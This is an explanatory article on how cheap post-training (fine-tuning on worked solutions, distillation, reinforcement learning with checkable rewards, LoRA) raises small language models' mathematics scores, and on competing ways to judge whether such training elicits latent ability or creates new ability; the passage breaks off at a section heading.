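# Eliciting reasoning ability from small language models with cheap post-training, and what the results show about latent capability

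## What is a small reasoning model, and how is its ability measured?

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A small language model has up to about 3 billion, which makes it small enough to run on a laptop. A small reasoning model is a small language model trained further to work through a problem in writing before it answers.

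Small models often score badly on mathematics tests and then score far better after very little extra training. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), for example, training on 56 problems raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 33.5% to between 67% and 70% on a set of 500 competition problems. It seems more likely that the model could already do much of this mathematics but did not than that 56 problems taught it algebra, geometry and number theory. Still, a score can double for other reasons, so this interpretation needs an argument. People who test models for safety care which explanation is right, because they need to know what a model could do after someone has spent a few dollars on it, as well as what it does by default.

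### From text prediction to reasoning

Training begins with text prediction on a very large scale, which produces a base model. Olmicro, a set of five small base models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, is an unusually open example of this stage. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and were pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens. Each model is then trained on another 100 billion tokens of curated text ("mid-training") and 100 billion more that extend the length of input it can handle.

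A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a mathematics question, it may write a solution, or it may write another question, since worksheets often list questions one after another.

Post-training is all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three main methods: training on example answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, the published description of a model with 1 billion parameters, lists them in the same order. Instruction tuning is part of the first method. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it pairs requests with example answers so that the model learns how to respond to a request. An instruction-tuned model will normally try to solve a mathematics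 question and show a few lines of working.

*Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (Raschka, 2026) describes a reasoning model as a conventional language model with more post-training, chiefly the kind that uses checkable rewards. The most visible change is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. These steps help the model compute the answer. A model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it must give 17 × 24 at once, it has only one token's worth of computation for it. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it uses more computation and can read these partial results when it adds them.

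Even a base model sometimes writes such steps, and a prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" makes them more likely. A reasoning model writes far more of them, often thousands of tokens, and may check a result or abandon an approach halfway. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tracked this change in a very large model during reinforcement learning. The model's answers grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

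### Four training techniques

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token in an example more probable given the tokens before it. The examples may come from people, another model or the model's own earlier attempts.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. For reasoning, this usually means SFT on the teacher's written solutions. DeepSeek-AI made its small reasoning models this way, using about 800,000 samples curated with its large model R1 and no reinforcement learning on the small models themselves. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the company found that these models outperformed its own attempts at applying reinforcement learning directly to smaller models.

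Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks each final answer against the known one, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. GRPO, a common form of RLVR, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. The model therefore trains on its own writing, and if every attempt at a problem fails, a reward for correct answers provides no training signal.

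LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits how much of the model can change, and it works with either SFT or RLVR. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 1,024 × 1,024, it holds about a million weights. A "rank 32" LoRA uses a 1,024 × 32 matrix for B and a 32 × 1,024 matrix for A, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers. At rank 1, it adjusts only 2,048.

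### The tests

Most of the evidence on small models comes from mathematics, largely because a program can mark it. Three tests recur.

GSM8K is the easiest of these benchmarks. Its test set has 1,319 primary-school word problems, which take a few steps of ordinary arithmetic. MATH-500 has 500 problems from school mathematics competitions, in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects, graded from level 1 to level 5. The mix leans towards the harder levels, with only 43 problems at level 1, by DeepSeek-AI's count. Many of the answers are fractions or formulas, so the marking program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, or it will mark some correct answers wrong.

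AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in the United States. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and a random guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right. With so few problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on MATH-500. Researchers write AIME24 for the 2024 set and AIME25 for the 2025 set.

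### How a score comes about

A percentage score on one of these tests depends on both the model and how someone runs it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model samples one. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on another.

Suppose a test has three problems. A model always solves the first, solves the second in one attempt out of four, and never solves the third. Its pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems, is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 42%. Its pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct. For the second problem that is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, and the average over the three problems rises to 56%. However many attempts the model gets, the third problem stays at zero. A higher pass@1 might mean that the model has become more reliable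 on the second problem or that it can now do the third, and the number alone does not distinguish them. (Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts takes some care and a formula of its own.)

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20% keep those probabilities. At 0.5 they move to about 94% and 6%, and at 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the likelier token. The model in the example would then give the same answer to the second problem every time, and would score either 33% or 67% with the same weights. DeepSeek-AI stopped using greedy decoding to test reasoning models with long answers because it led to more repetition and to scores that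 varied considerably between versions of the same model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that changing the temperature alone could move a model's accuracy by up to 15 points.

The token limit matters at least as much. This is the maximum length of response that a test allows, and a model that reaches it before stating an answer normally gets no credit. If the model above needs 3,000 tokens for the first problem and the limit is 2,000, its pass@1 falls from 42% to 8%. Training that only shortened those solutions would then bring the score back to 42%, a fivefold gain, without teaching the model any new mathematics. Limits in published work do differ this much. Hochlehnert and colleagues list one small reasoning model whose developers tested it with a limit of 3,000 tokens and many others with a limit of 32,768.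 *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that even with a limit of the larger size, Qwen3.5-0.8B, another small Alibaba model, fails to finish about 90% of its responses, often because it gets stuck repeating itself.

### What "cheap" means

Claims of cheapness refer to at least four different quantities, and a method can be cheap in one and not in another.

Researchers usually rent graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour, so cost depends on computing time. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of $9 for its best small reasoning model, with $8 for training and $1 for testing. At the paper's rate of about $1 per GPU-hour, training took about eight GPU-hours. The $9 covers one run up to its best point. Someone who did not know in advance where that point lay would have paid $31 to train and test every saved version from that run, and all the paper's experiments cost $526. These sums are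 still small compared with the computing needed for Olmicro. According to a summary in PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), the technical report estimates that training the 2.7-billion-parameter model takes 103 days on a machine with eight GPUs. That is about 20,000 GPU-hours, on much faster chips than those used for *Tina*.

Training can also use few examples, with a few dozen problems instead of tens or hundreds of thousands, but the number depends on what counts as an example. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained models on 50 problems. To choose them, it had the model attempt each of 150 problems 20 times and kept some of those the model solved only part of the time. The training set itself contained 1,000 written attempts.

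The last quantity is the number of trained parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which means billions even for many small models. LoRA reduces this to millions, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reduces it to 13. The number can also be small without any training in the usual sense. One edit changes 131,072 of the 873 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B (*A Bias in Disguise*, 2026). When *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reproduced it, the model went from 9 to 57 correct answers out of 100. Training few parameters can still take a lot of computation, because in RLVR the whole model has to run to generate its attempts, however many parameters are adjusted.

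All four quantities describe only the last step, and the earlier steps can cost far more. Wang and colleagues built the $9 model from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek-AI had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 800,000 samples mentioned above. Post-training R1 and preparing those samples took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, not counting the text prediction stage of either the large model or the small one. Before the $9 training began, the small model already scored 82.6% on MATH-500 and 23.3% on AIME24 in Wang and colleagues' own tests. They say they chose it partly because it probably had a head start in reasoning.

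Many papers use "base model" for whatever model they start from, which makes it easy to miss that the model may already have had post-training. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the term for the distilled model they start from. It is clearer to reserve "base model" for a model that has had no post-training, and to call the model to which a method is applied the "starting model". The starting model's score is the baseline for measuring any gain.

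Starting from a true base model removes some of the hidden earlier training, but not all of it. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest Olmicro base model, with no training on a teacher's solutions in between, raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%. But the base model had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text and the 100 billion curated tokens of mid-training, and the reinforcement learning built on whatever mathematics they contained. According to PyTorchKR's summary of the Olmicro report, the small models in Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families were themselves distilled from larger ones, so some of the ability a cheap method finds in them may have come from a much more expensive model.

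## What separates eliciting an ability from creating one?

Elicitation makes a model show an ability it already has, while capability creation gives it a new one. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has learned algebra, for example. A model that fails every algebra problem may not have learned it, or may only be writing its answers in a form that the grading program rejects. Raghavendra, a researcher who carried out more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, says that many capabilities of base models are so hard to use that it is difficult to say whether the model has learned them at all.

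A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but shows after a small intervention that does not itself supply the ability. To judge whether an intervention supplied the ability, researchers have looked at the resources the training used, whether the starting model already succeeds when given enough attempts, and how much information the training adds to the weights.

### Judging by cost

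A base model learns from trillions of tokens, so if post-training on a thousand examples is enough for it to show an ability, those examples probably did not teach the ability from scratch.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this argument its best-known form in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers rated its answers to 300 new prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. From these results the paper drew the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. On this view, later training teaches the model which formats to use with people, and a small set of examples should be enough for that.

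Human preference is a reasonable way to judge responses to most of LIMA's prompts, which were requests for things like advice, explanations and stories, but it is a poor way to judge arithmetic. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the GSM8K copy scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers side by side, using the same judging prompt as LIMA, it chose the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time.

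Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by type of error. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but errors of reasoning and calculation kept falling as the training set grew to 7,500. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their curves are evidence against the claim that a handful of examples is enough, but weaker evidence that the later examples created a new ability. A model that gets a calculation right half the time may need thousands of examples to do it reliably, even if it learns no new kind of calculation.

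Lambert defends a broader version of the idea on his site Interconnects, in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares a base model to the chassis and engine with which a Formula 1 team starts the season. The team can make the car much faster during the year by improving the aerodynamics and other systems on the same chassis. Post-training, he says, similarly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an Ai2 model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with mostly the same pretraining.

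Lambert nevertheless thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, because of the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can lead a base model to write a full chain of thought and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is far more than a change of style.

The main objection Lambert considers is that post-training teaches specific skills. Supporters can point to OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples. Lambert replies that most of that improvement came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts now achieves much more than those millions of examples did. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data.

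These replies make elicitation plausible, but they do not rule out that training created the ability. Early gains also appear when a model learns something from scratch and its improvement follows a power law. The number of prompts understates how much data reinforcement learning uses, because the model makes many attempts at each prompt. An engineer can sensibly assume by default that pretraining contained the skill, but someone testing for latent ability is trying to find out whether it did.

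A more basic problem with using a small amount of training as evidence of elicitation is that a model can learn some new things from very little. One sentence can tell a model a password, but it supplies the password rather than eliciting it. Raghavendra and colleagues made a similar point with 100 news events from after their model's pretraining data ended. A model can learn such facts from a little fine-tuning, though it certainly didn't have them before. An ability that appears after little training is therefore a reason to suspect elicitation, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well we know what the training examples contained.

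### Judging by reach

A more direct approach is to sample many solutions from the starting model before training it. If any of them is correct, the training did not have to create the behaviour.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce its "accessible support". They define elicitation as training that makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creation as training that adds new behaviours to it.

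The word "practically" is essential to the definition. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it also gives some to every possible text. If a solution is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 10%, the probability of that exact text is 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is tiny but not zero. Without limits on effort, every behaviour would count as something the model could already do, and even teaching it a language absent from its training data would be elicitation. Li and Liu therefore require the behaviour to appear under finite limits on sampling, search, optimisation and distance from the starting model.

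(The probability of a single text is also the wrong figure for a mathematics problem, which has a great many acceptable solutions. The useful figure is their combined probability, which is the chance that one attempt succeeds.)

Li and Liu use a formula to show how a large gain can come from elicitation alone. Many forms of reinforcement learning maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best solution to this trade-off has a simple form:

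new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the products by their total gives probabilities that add up to 1. With β = 0.2 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, correct answers get a factor of exp(5), or about 148, and wrong answers get a factor of 1. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, the two weights are 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the new chance of success is 1.48 / 2.47, or 60%. If it is right one time in a billion, the new chance is about one in seven million.

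The result depends heavily on β, as a few more cases show.

| Chance of success before | After, with β = 0.2 | After, with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 13% | over 99.9% |
| one in a million | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| one in a billion | 0.000015% | 33% |

With β = 0.2, behaviour that occurred 1% of the time becomes the usual outcome, while much rarer behaviour stays rare. Li and Liu explain this with the logarithm of the odds, to which the reward adds 1/β = 5. At a 1% success rate, the odds are 1 to 99 and their logarithm is −4.6. Adding 5 makes it slightly positive, so the correct answer becomes more likely than not. A success rate of one in a billion starts at −20.7, so success is still very rare after adding 5. A small change in β can therefore make a rare behaviour appear suddenly, without giving the model a new ability.

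Weakening the penalty does not remove this limit in practice, because a training run can reward only the answers that the model writes. The 33% in the right-hand column, for a success rate of one in a billion, is the formula's ideal end point. At that success rate, 100,000 attempts have about one chance in 10,000 of including a correct answer, and a run without one has nothing to reinforce, whatever β is. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that the model almost never solved, and found that reward raised the solve rate on a problem only once the model had sampled a success on it.

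Li and Liu describe the possible behaviours as a landscape. The model produces behaviours in "basins" steadily under ordinary sampling, while those in "tails" are rare in single attempts but appear in larger samples. Making either kind more frequent is elicitation. Behaviours behind "barriers" need a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling cannot reliably reach them. Training can reach them if something else changes how attempts are generated, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or access to tools. Behaviours beyond the barriers have no support in the model at all, so training needs new information from outside to produce them.

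On this account, the training method alone doesn't show whether an ability was elicited or created. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can introduce behaviour that the small model would never have produced, and reinforcement learning with a strong penalty mostly reweights existing behaviour, even though people often describe SFT as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but they credit the search or new information that accompanies the reward. They also point out that reinforcement learning may beat ordinary SFT only because the reward selects rare successes that the SFT examples lack. A fairer comparison would use selected successes for SFT too.

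There is evidence that reinforcement learning can elicit abilities and that it can create them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could solve within 64 attempts all 29 GSM8K problems on which the training corrected its answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the base model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model solved them reliably within 16.

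The test's main weakness is that its result can depend on the budget the researcher chooses. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) took unfinished solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and had the model continue each one 64 times. In 76 cases the first eight continuations all failed, but in 28 of those at least one of the 64 succeeded. A researcher who had stopped at eight would have classed all 76 as out of reach. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no single correct way to estimate it, and they say that it depends on the model, the sampling method, the marking and the computing budget. A claim that a model could not do something is therefore incomplete unless it includes these conditions, as in "the model did not do this in 1,000 attempts at temperature 1."

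### Judging by information

Reach describes the model before training. The other approach is to measure what training adds. If the model already has an ability, a little information should be enough to indicate which ability to use; otherwise, the training data have to supply the ability itself.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this distinction into a quantity one can compute from a training run's records. They call creating an ability "teaching". The calculation has four steps.

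1. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss on the correct answer. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives that answer, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits.
2. Train on the example, move to the next one, and add up the losses from this first pass through the data.
3. Finish the training, with further passes if they help, and measure the final model's average loss on test examples that it has not trained on.
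4. Subtract that final test loss once for each training example. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL.

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it and L is the final test loss. It measures how much worse the model's predictions were during training than at the end.

The name comes from data compression. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. Both have the same starting model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each answer they both update their copies. Answers with high predicted probability take few bits, and unlikely ones take many. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the losses from the first pass add up to the number of bits she sent. Even with the trained model, sending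 answers to new questions would still take some bits. EDL leaves out that part of the total and keeps the part that made the model better at predicting.

Two hypothetical learners each train on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. Both start by guessing, at a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a test loss of 0.2 bits, which corresponds to giving the right option a probability of 87%. Each therefore starts with an excess loss of 1.8 bits above its final loss.

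One learner has that excess of 1.8 bits on each of the first ten questions and none afterwards, so its EDL is 10 × 1.8 = 18 bits. The other improves evenly, and its excess falls from 1.8 bits to zero over the whole set. Its average excess is 0.9 bits, which gives an EDL of about 900 bits. A table of scores before and after training would show the same gain for both, but the first learner looks like a model that only had to find out what kind of answer was expected, while the second looks like one that had to learn the subject.

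Donoway and colleagues check the measure on several toy models. The most important has random labels. Suppose that each question has four possible answers and that someone picks the "correct" one by chance. The model pays 2 bits for each new label during training. It may memorise every one of them, but the labels in the test are random too, so its loss there cannot fall below 2 bits. Over 1,000 examples the calculation gives 2,000 − 2,000 = 0. EDL therefore ignores both the effort of training and the amount the model memorises, unless they help it with new questions. (It can even come out negative if training makes the model worse.)

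In another toy model, a learner is choosing among eight rules that all give different answers to one question. It gives each answer a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the true answer is 3 bits, and seeing that answer eliminates the other seven rules. If the rules disagree in the same way on later questions, that one example reduces the loss on each of them by 3 bits. The paper illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all possible responses. A capable model may need just one example to identify which kind of answer the user wants, so a very small training set can produce a very large gain without teaching arithmetic.

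Learning the answer format complicates the measurement. If a task requires answers of the form "The answer is X", the model has to learn both the wording and how to find X. It usually learns the wording first, and the bits it gains from this can hide slower progress on the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. This matters a great deal for chains of thought. If a worked solution has 4,000 tokens and a model gains 0.05 bits on each by adapting to the teacher's phrasing, that solution contributes 200 bits, more than ten times the total for the 18-bit learner above.

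The remaining toy models cover abilities made up of parts. A rule that saves 2 bits but applies to only 1% of inputs improves the average by 0.02 bits, so EDL can be low even when a model improves a lot on rare problems. When a task consists of K separate concepts and each example shows one at random, the EDL per example rises, peaks at about 1.8 × K examples (about 180 for 100 concepts), and then falls as the examples begin to repeat concepts the model already knows. It rises at first because a model that has seen few of the concepts still does badly on the test, and so has learned little that generalises.

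Donoway and colleagues propose using EDL to tell the two processes apart. In elicitation, the EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows and the total is small for the improvement it brings, whereas in teaching, the EDL per example may rise at first and the total is large. They report finding these patterns in models from 1 to 14 billion parameters. More convincingly, they also changed what the model knew beforehand. They report that after they taught it a skill such as multiplication, a task that had shown the signs of teaching showed those of elicitation and needed 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning, also finds that a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* approaches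 the same distinction by counting trained parameters instead of bits.

EDL has limits as a test. It depends on the training procedure. A learning rate ten times smaller can keep the loss high for longer and raise the EDL, even if the final model is just as good, so a badly tuned run could make elicitation look like teaching. So far the theory covers only SFT, not the RLVR behind many of the gains small models make from cheap post-training. Finally, EDL measures prediction, so it does not show whether a model predicts better because it has a method or because it has found a statistical shortcut.

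### A precise version of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Measuring information can also repair the hypothesis from *LIMA*, whose critics and supporters had been using "knowledge" and "capabilities" in different senses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these words with a measure of task complexity, defined as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on the task. The complexity may be much lower if the program can use a model's weights without counting them toward its length. The difference is the information that the model contains about the task. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a model need only a short program once the pretrained model is available.

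Measuring program length in bits makes it possible to compare different ways of adapting a model. A program can contain a few compressed training examples, a small set of adapter weights such as a LoRA, or a prompt. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. That program is shorter than many emails and seems very unlikely to contain primary-school mathematics.

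The results for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, are less favorable to the hypothesis. Its pretrained version could reach 58.4% on GSM8K, but performance kept improving until the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model's full weights. After the developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included the GSM8K training set.

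Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition, which answers an earlier criticism by Raghavendra and colleagues, who had shown that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance. The new definition allows for this, since the same model may need a few hundred bytes to reach 70% and far more to reach 90%. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raised a different criticism. It counted knowledge as superficial if retraining only the model's output layer could bring it out, and found that this was not enough for mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to require that an ability be accessible that way.

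The new definition deliberately sets no threshold for how short a program must be. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every published length is an upper limit, and the 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 may reflect the methods tried more than the model itself. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. A change of a few bytes may take a long and expensive search to find, and people worried about cheap misuse of a model would also want to know what that search cost.

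### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions agree on easy cases. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five and training raises that to four out of five, the training elicited the ability. If training on a textbook teaches the model the grammar of an unfamiliar language, the training created the ability. Two other kinds of case are harder to classify.

Combining known skills can count as either elicitation or creation. Suppose a problem needs five steps, all familiar to the model from other problems, but the model chooses the right step only 5% of the time at each point. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If training raises each choice to 90%, that chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. This is creation if judged by reach, because the starting model would almost never produce a full solution in any ordinary number of attempts. It may well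 be elicitation if judged by information, since the model already had every skill and only had to learn when to use each one. Researchers who study how models combine skills therefore have to specify whether they are testing for the skills or for the procedure that combines them.

Such cases are even harder to classify when the model gets outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that starts with problems the model fails on every attempt. A little guidance from a teacher model leads to some successes, and reinforcement learning then makes them frequent. The reinforcement learning step itself reweights solutions the model can already produce by that point, so whether the whole procedure is elicitation depends on the guidance. A hint such as "try small cases first" may only direct the model to something it knows, whereas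 a hint that contains the key step of a proof supplies part of the ability.

The other hard case is a rare success that becomes common, as when the success rate rises from one in a million to one in two. Before the change, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of seeing a success, and so will almost certainly report that the model cannot do the task. With ten million attempts, the tester would almost certainly see one and report that it can. In Li and Liu's formula, this change requires a β of about 0.07, so reweighting could in principle produce it, provided that the training run samples at least one success to reward.

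On the information view, the distinction depends on why success was rare. Raising the success rate from one in a million to one in two saves about 19 bits on each problem. If all the failures came from a single misunderstanding, such as misreading what the question required, one good example could correct it and unlock the ability, and the EDL would be about 19 bits in total. If the problems called for 500 different tricks that the model had to learn separately, it would need a dataset covering all of them, and the EDL would approach 500 × 19, or 9,500 bits. The success rates before and after training would be the same in both cases.

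## Can a few worked solutions make a small model reason?

One cheap way to improve a model's reasoning is distillation with very few examples. Researchers call a teacher model's solution a reasoning trace when it includes the whole chain of thought, with its checks and false starts. Training on a thousand traces or fewer has greatly improved models with 32 billion parameters. Small models have mostly gained little from that many, though some have become very strong after training on far more.

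### How training on traces works

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, most of them in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They discarded badly formatted examples, and then any question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer. From the 24,496 that remained, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long traces. Together with 384 examples that they took directly from trusted sources, these made up a training set of 1,000.

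Fine-tuning then lowers the loss on each token of the trace and the solution. The 1,000 examples average 4,700 tokens each, and the final answer takes up only a few of them. The loss doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. Muennighoff and colleagues kept wrong solutions because they wanted to capture the reasoning process, and their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the set correct. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, kept only solutions with correct answers, but SFT still trains a model only to reproduce the text.

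A model may learn the layout of reasoning before its substance because phrases that restate the question, open a check or introduce another approach recur across traces, while the key step of a particular problem may appear only once. A few traces are enough to teach a model where "wait" usually comes, and this lowers the loss whether or not the model can carry out the check that should follow. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the tokens that moved most in a model's ranking after training on long traces were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

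The model also works from different text in training and testing. During SFT, it predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, which is usually sound. In a test, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. It can therefore get better at predicting the teacher's traces without solving more problems.

The structure of a worked solution still matters if the model already has the skills the solution uses. A model that can check a calculation, for example, benefits from learning when to do so. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades, according to how well they explained and checked their steps. A 32-billion-parameter model scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 when trained on the best grade than when trained on the worst. Snorkel AI, a data company, summarises an experiment that trained a model of the same size on 17,000 R1 traces and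 found that the structure of a trace mattered more than the content of its individual steps.

### What about 1,000 traces did for large models

*s1* and *LIMO*, both from early 2025, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model more than ten times the size of a small one. Training in *s1* took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME24 and from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH-500. *LIMO* used 817 problems selected from tens of millions and reported a rise from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME24 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500.

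The two AIME24 baselines differ by ten points for the same starting model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with greedy decoding, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at temperature 0.7. The gains are large against either baseline, but this difference makes their exact size uncertain.

Both teams interpret their results as elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason is already present after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues go further and propose that the number of examples a model needs, its "elicitation threshold", depends on how complete its knowledge is and how well the examples demonstrate how to use that knowledge, rather than on the difficulty of the task.

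Their comparisons with other data and models support this better than the gains do. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours, the model scored 53.3% on AIME24, one problem more than with 1,000 examples, and did no better on MATH-500. If the model had mainly been learning mathematics from the traces, it should have learned more from 59 times as many. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but weaker mathematical pretraining, on the LIMO data. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH-500, so size alone is evidently not enough.

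However, the choice of traces mattered more than the word "activates" suggests. The *s1* model scored 50.0% on AIME24, but only 36.7% when trained on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool. A week after releasing the model, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions, and the AIME25 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% (from 8 problems to 15). R1's traces may demonstrate more clearly the skills the model already had. They may also contain useful methods that Gemini's lack, and these scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

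Another well-known result from *s1* is weaker evidence of elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues controlled how long the model thought by cutting it off early or by adding the word "Wait" when it would have stopped. Accuracy rose as they allowed more thinking, up to 56.7% on AIME24. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same pattern in models with and without training on traces, and attributed it mainly to the early cut-offs, which lower accuracy when the model is allowed little thinking.

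### Small models and strong teachers

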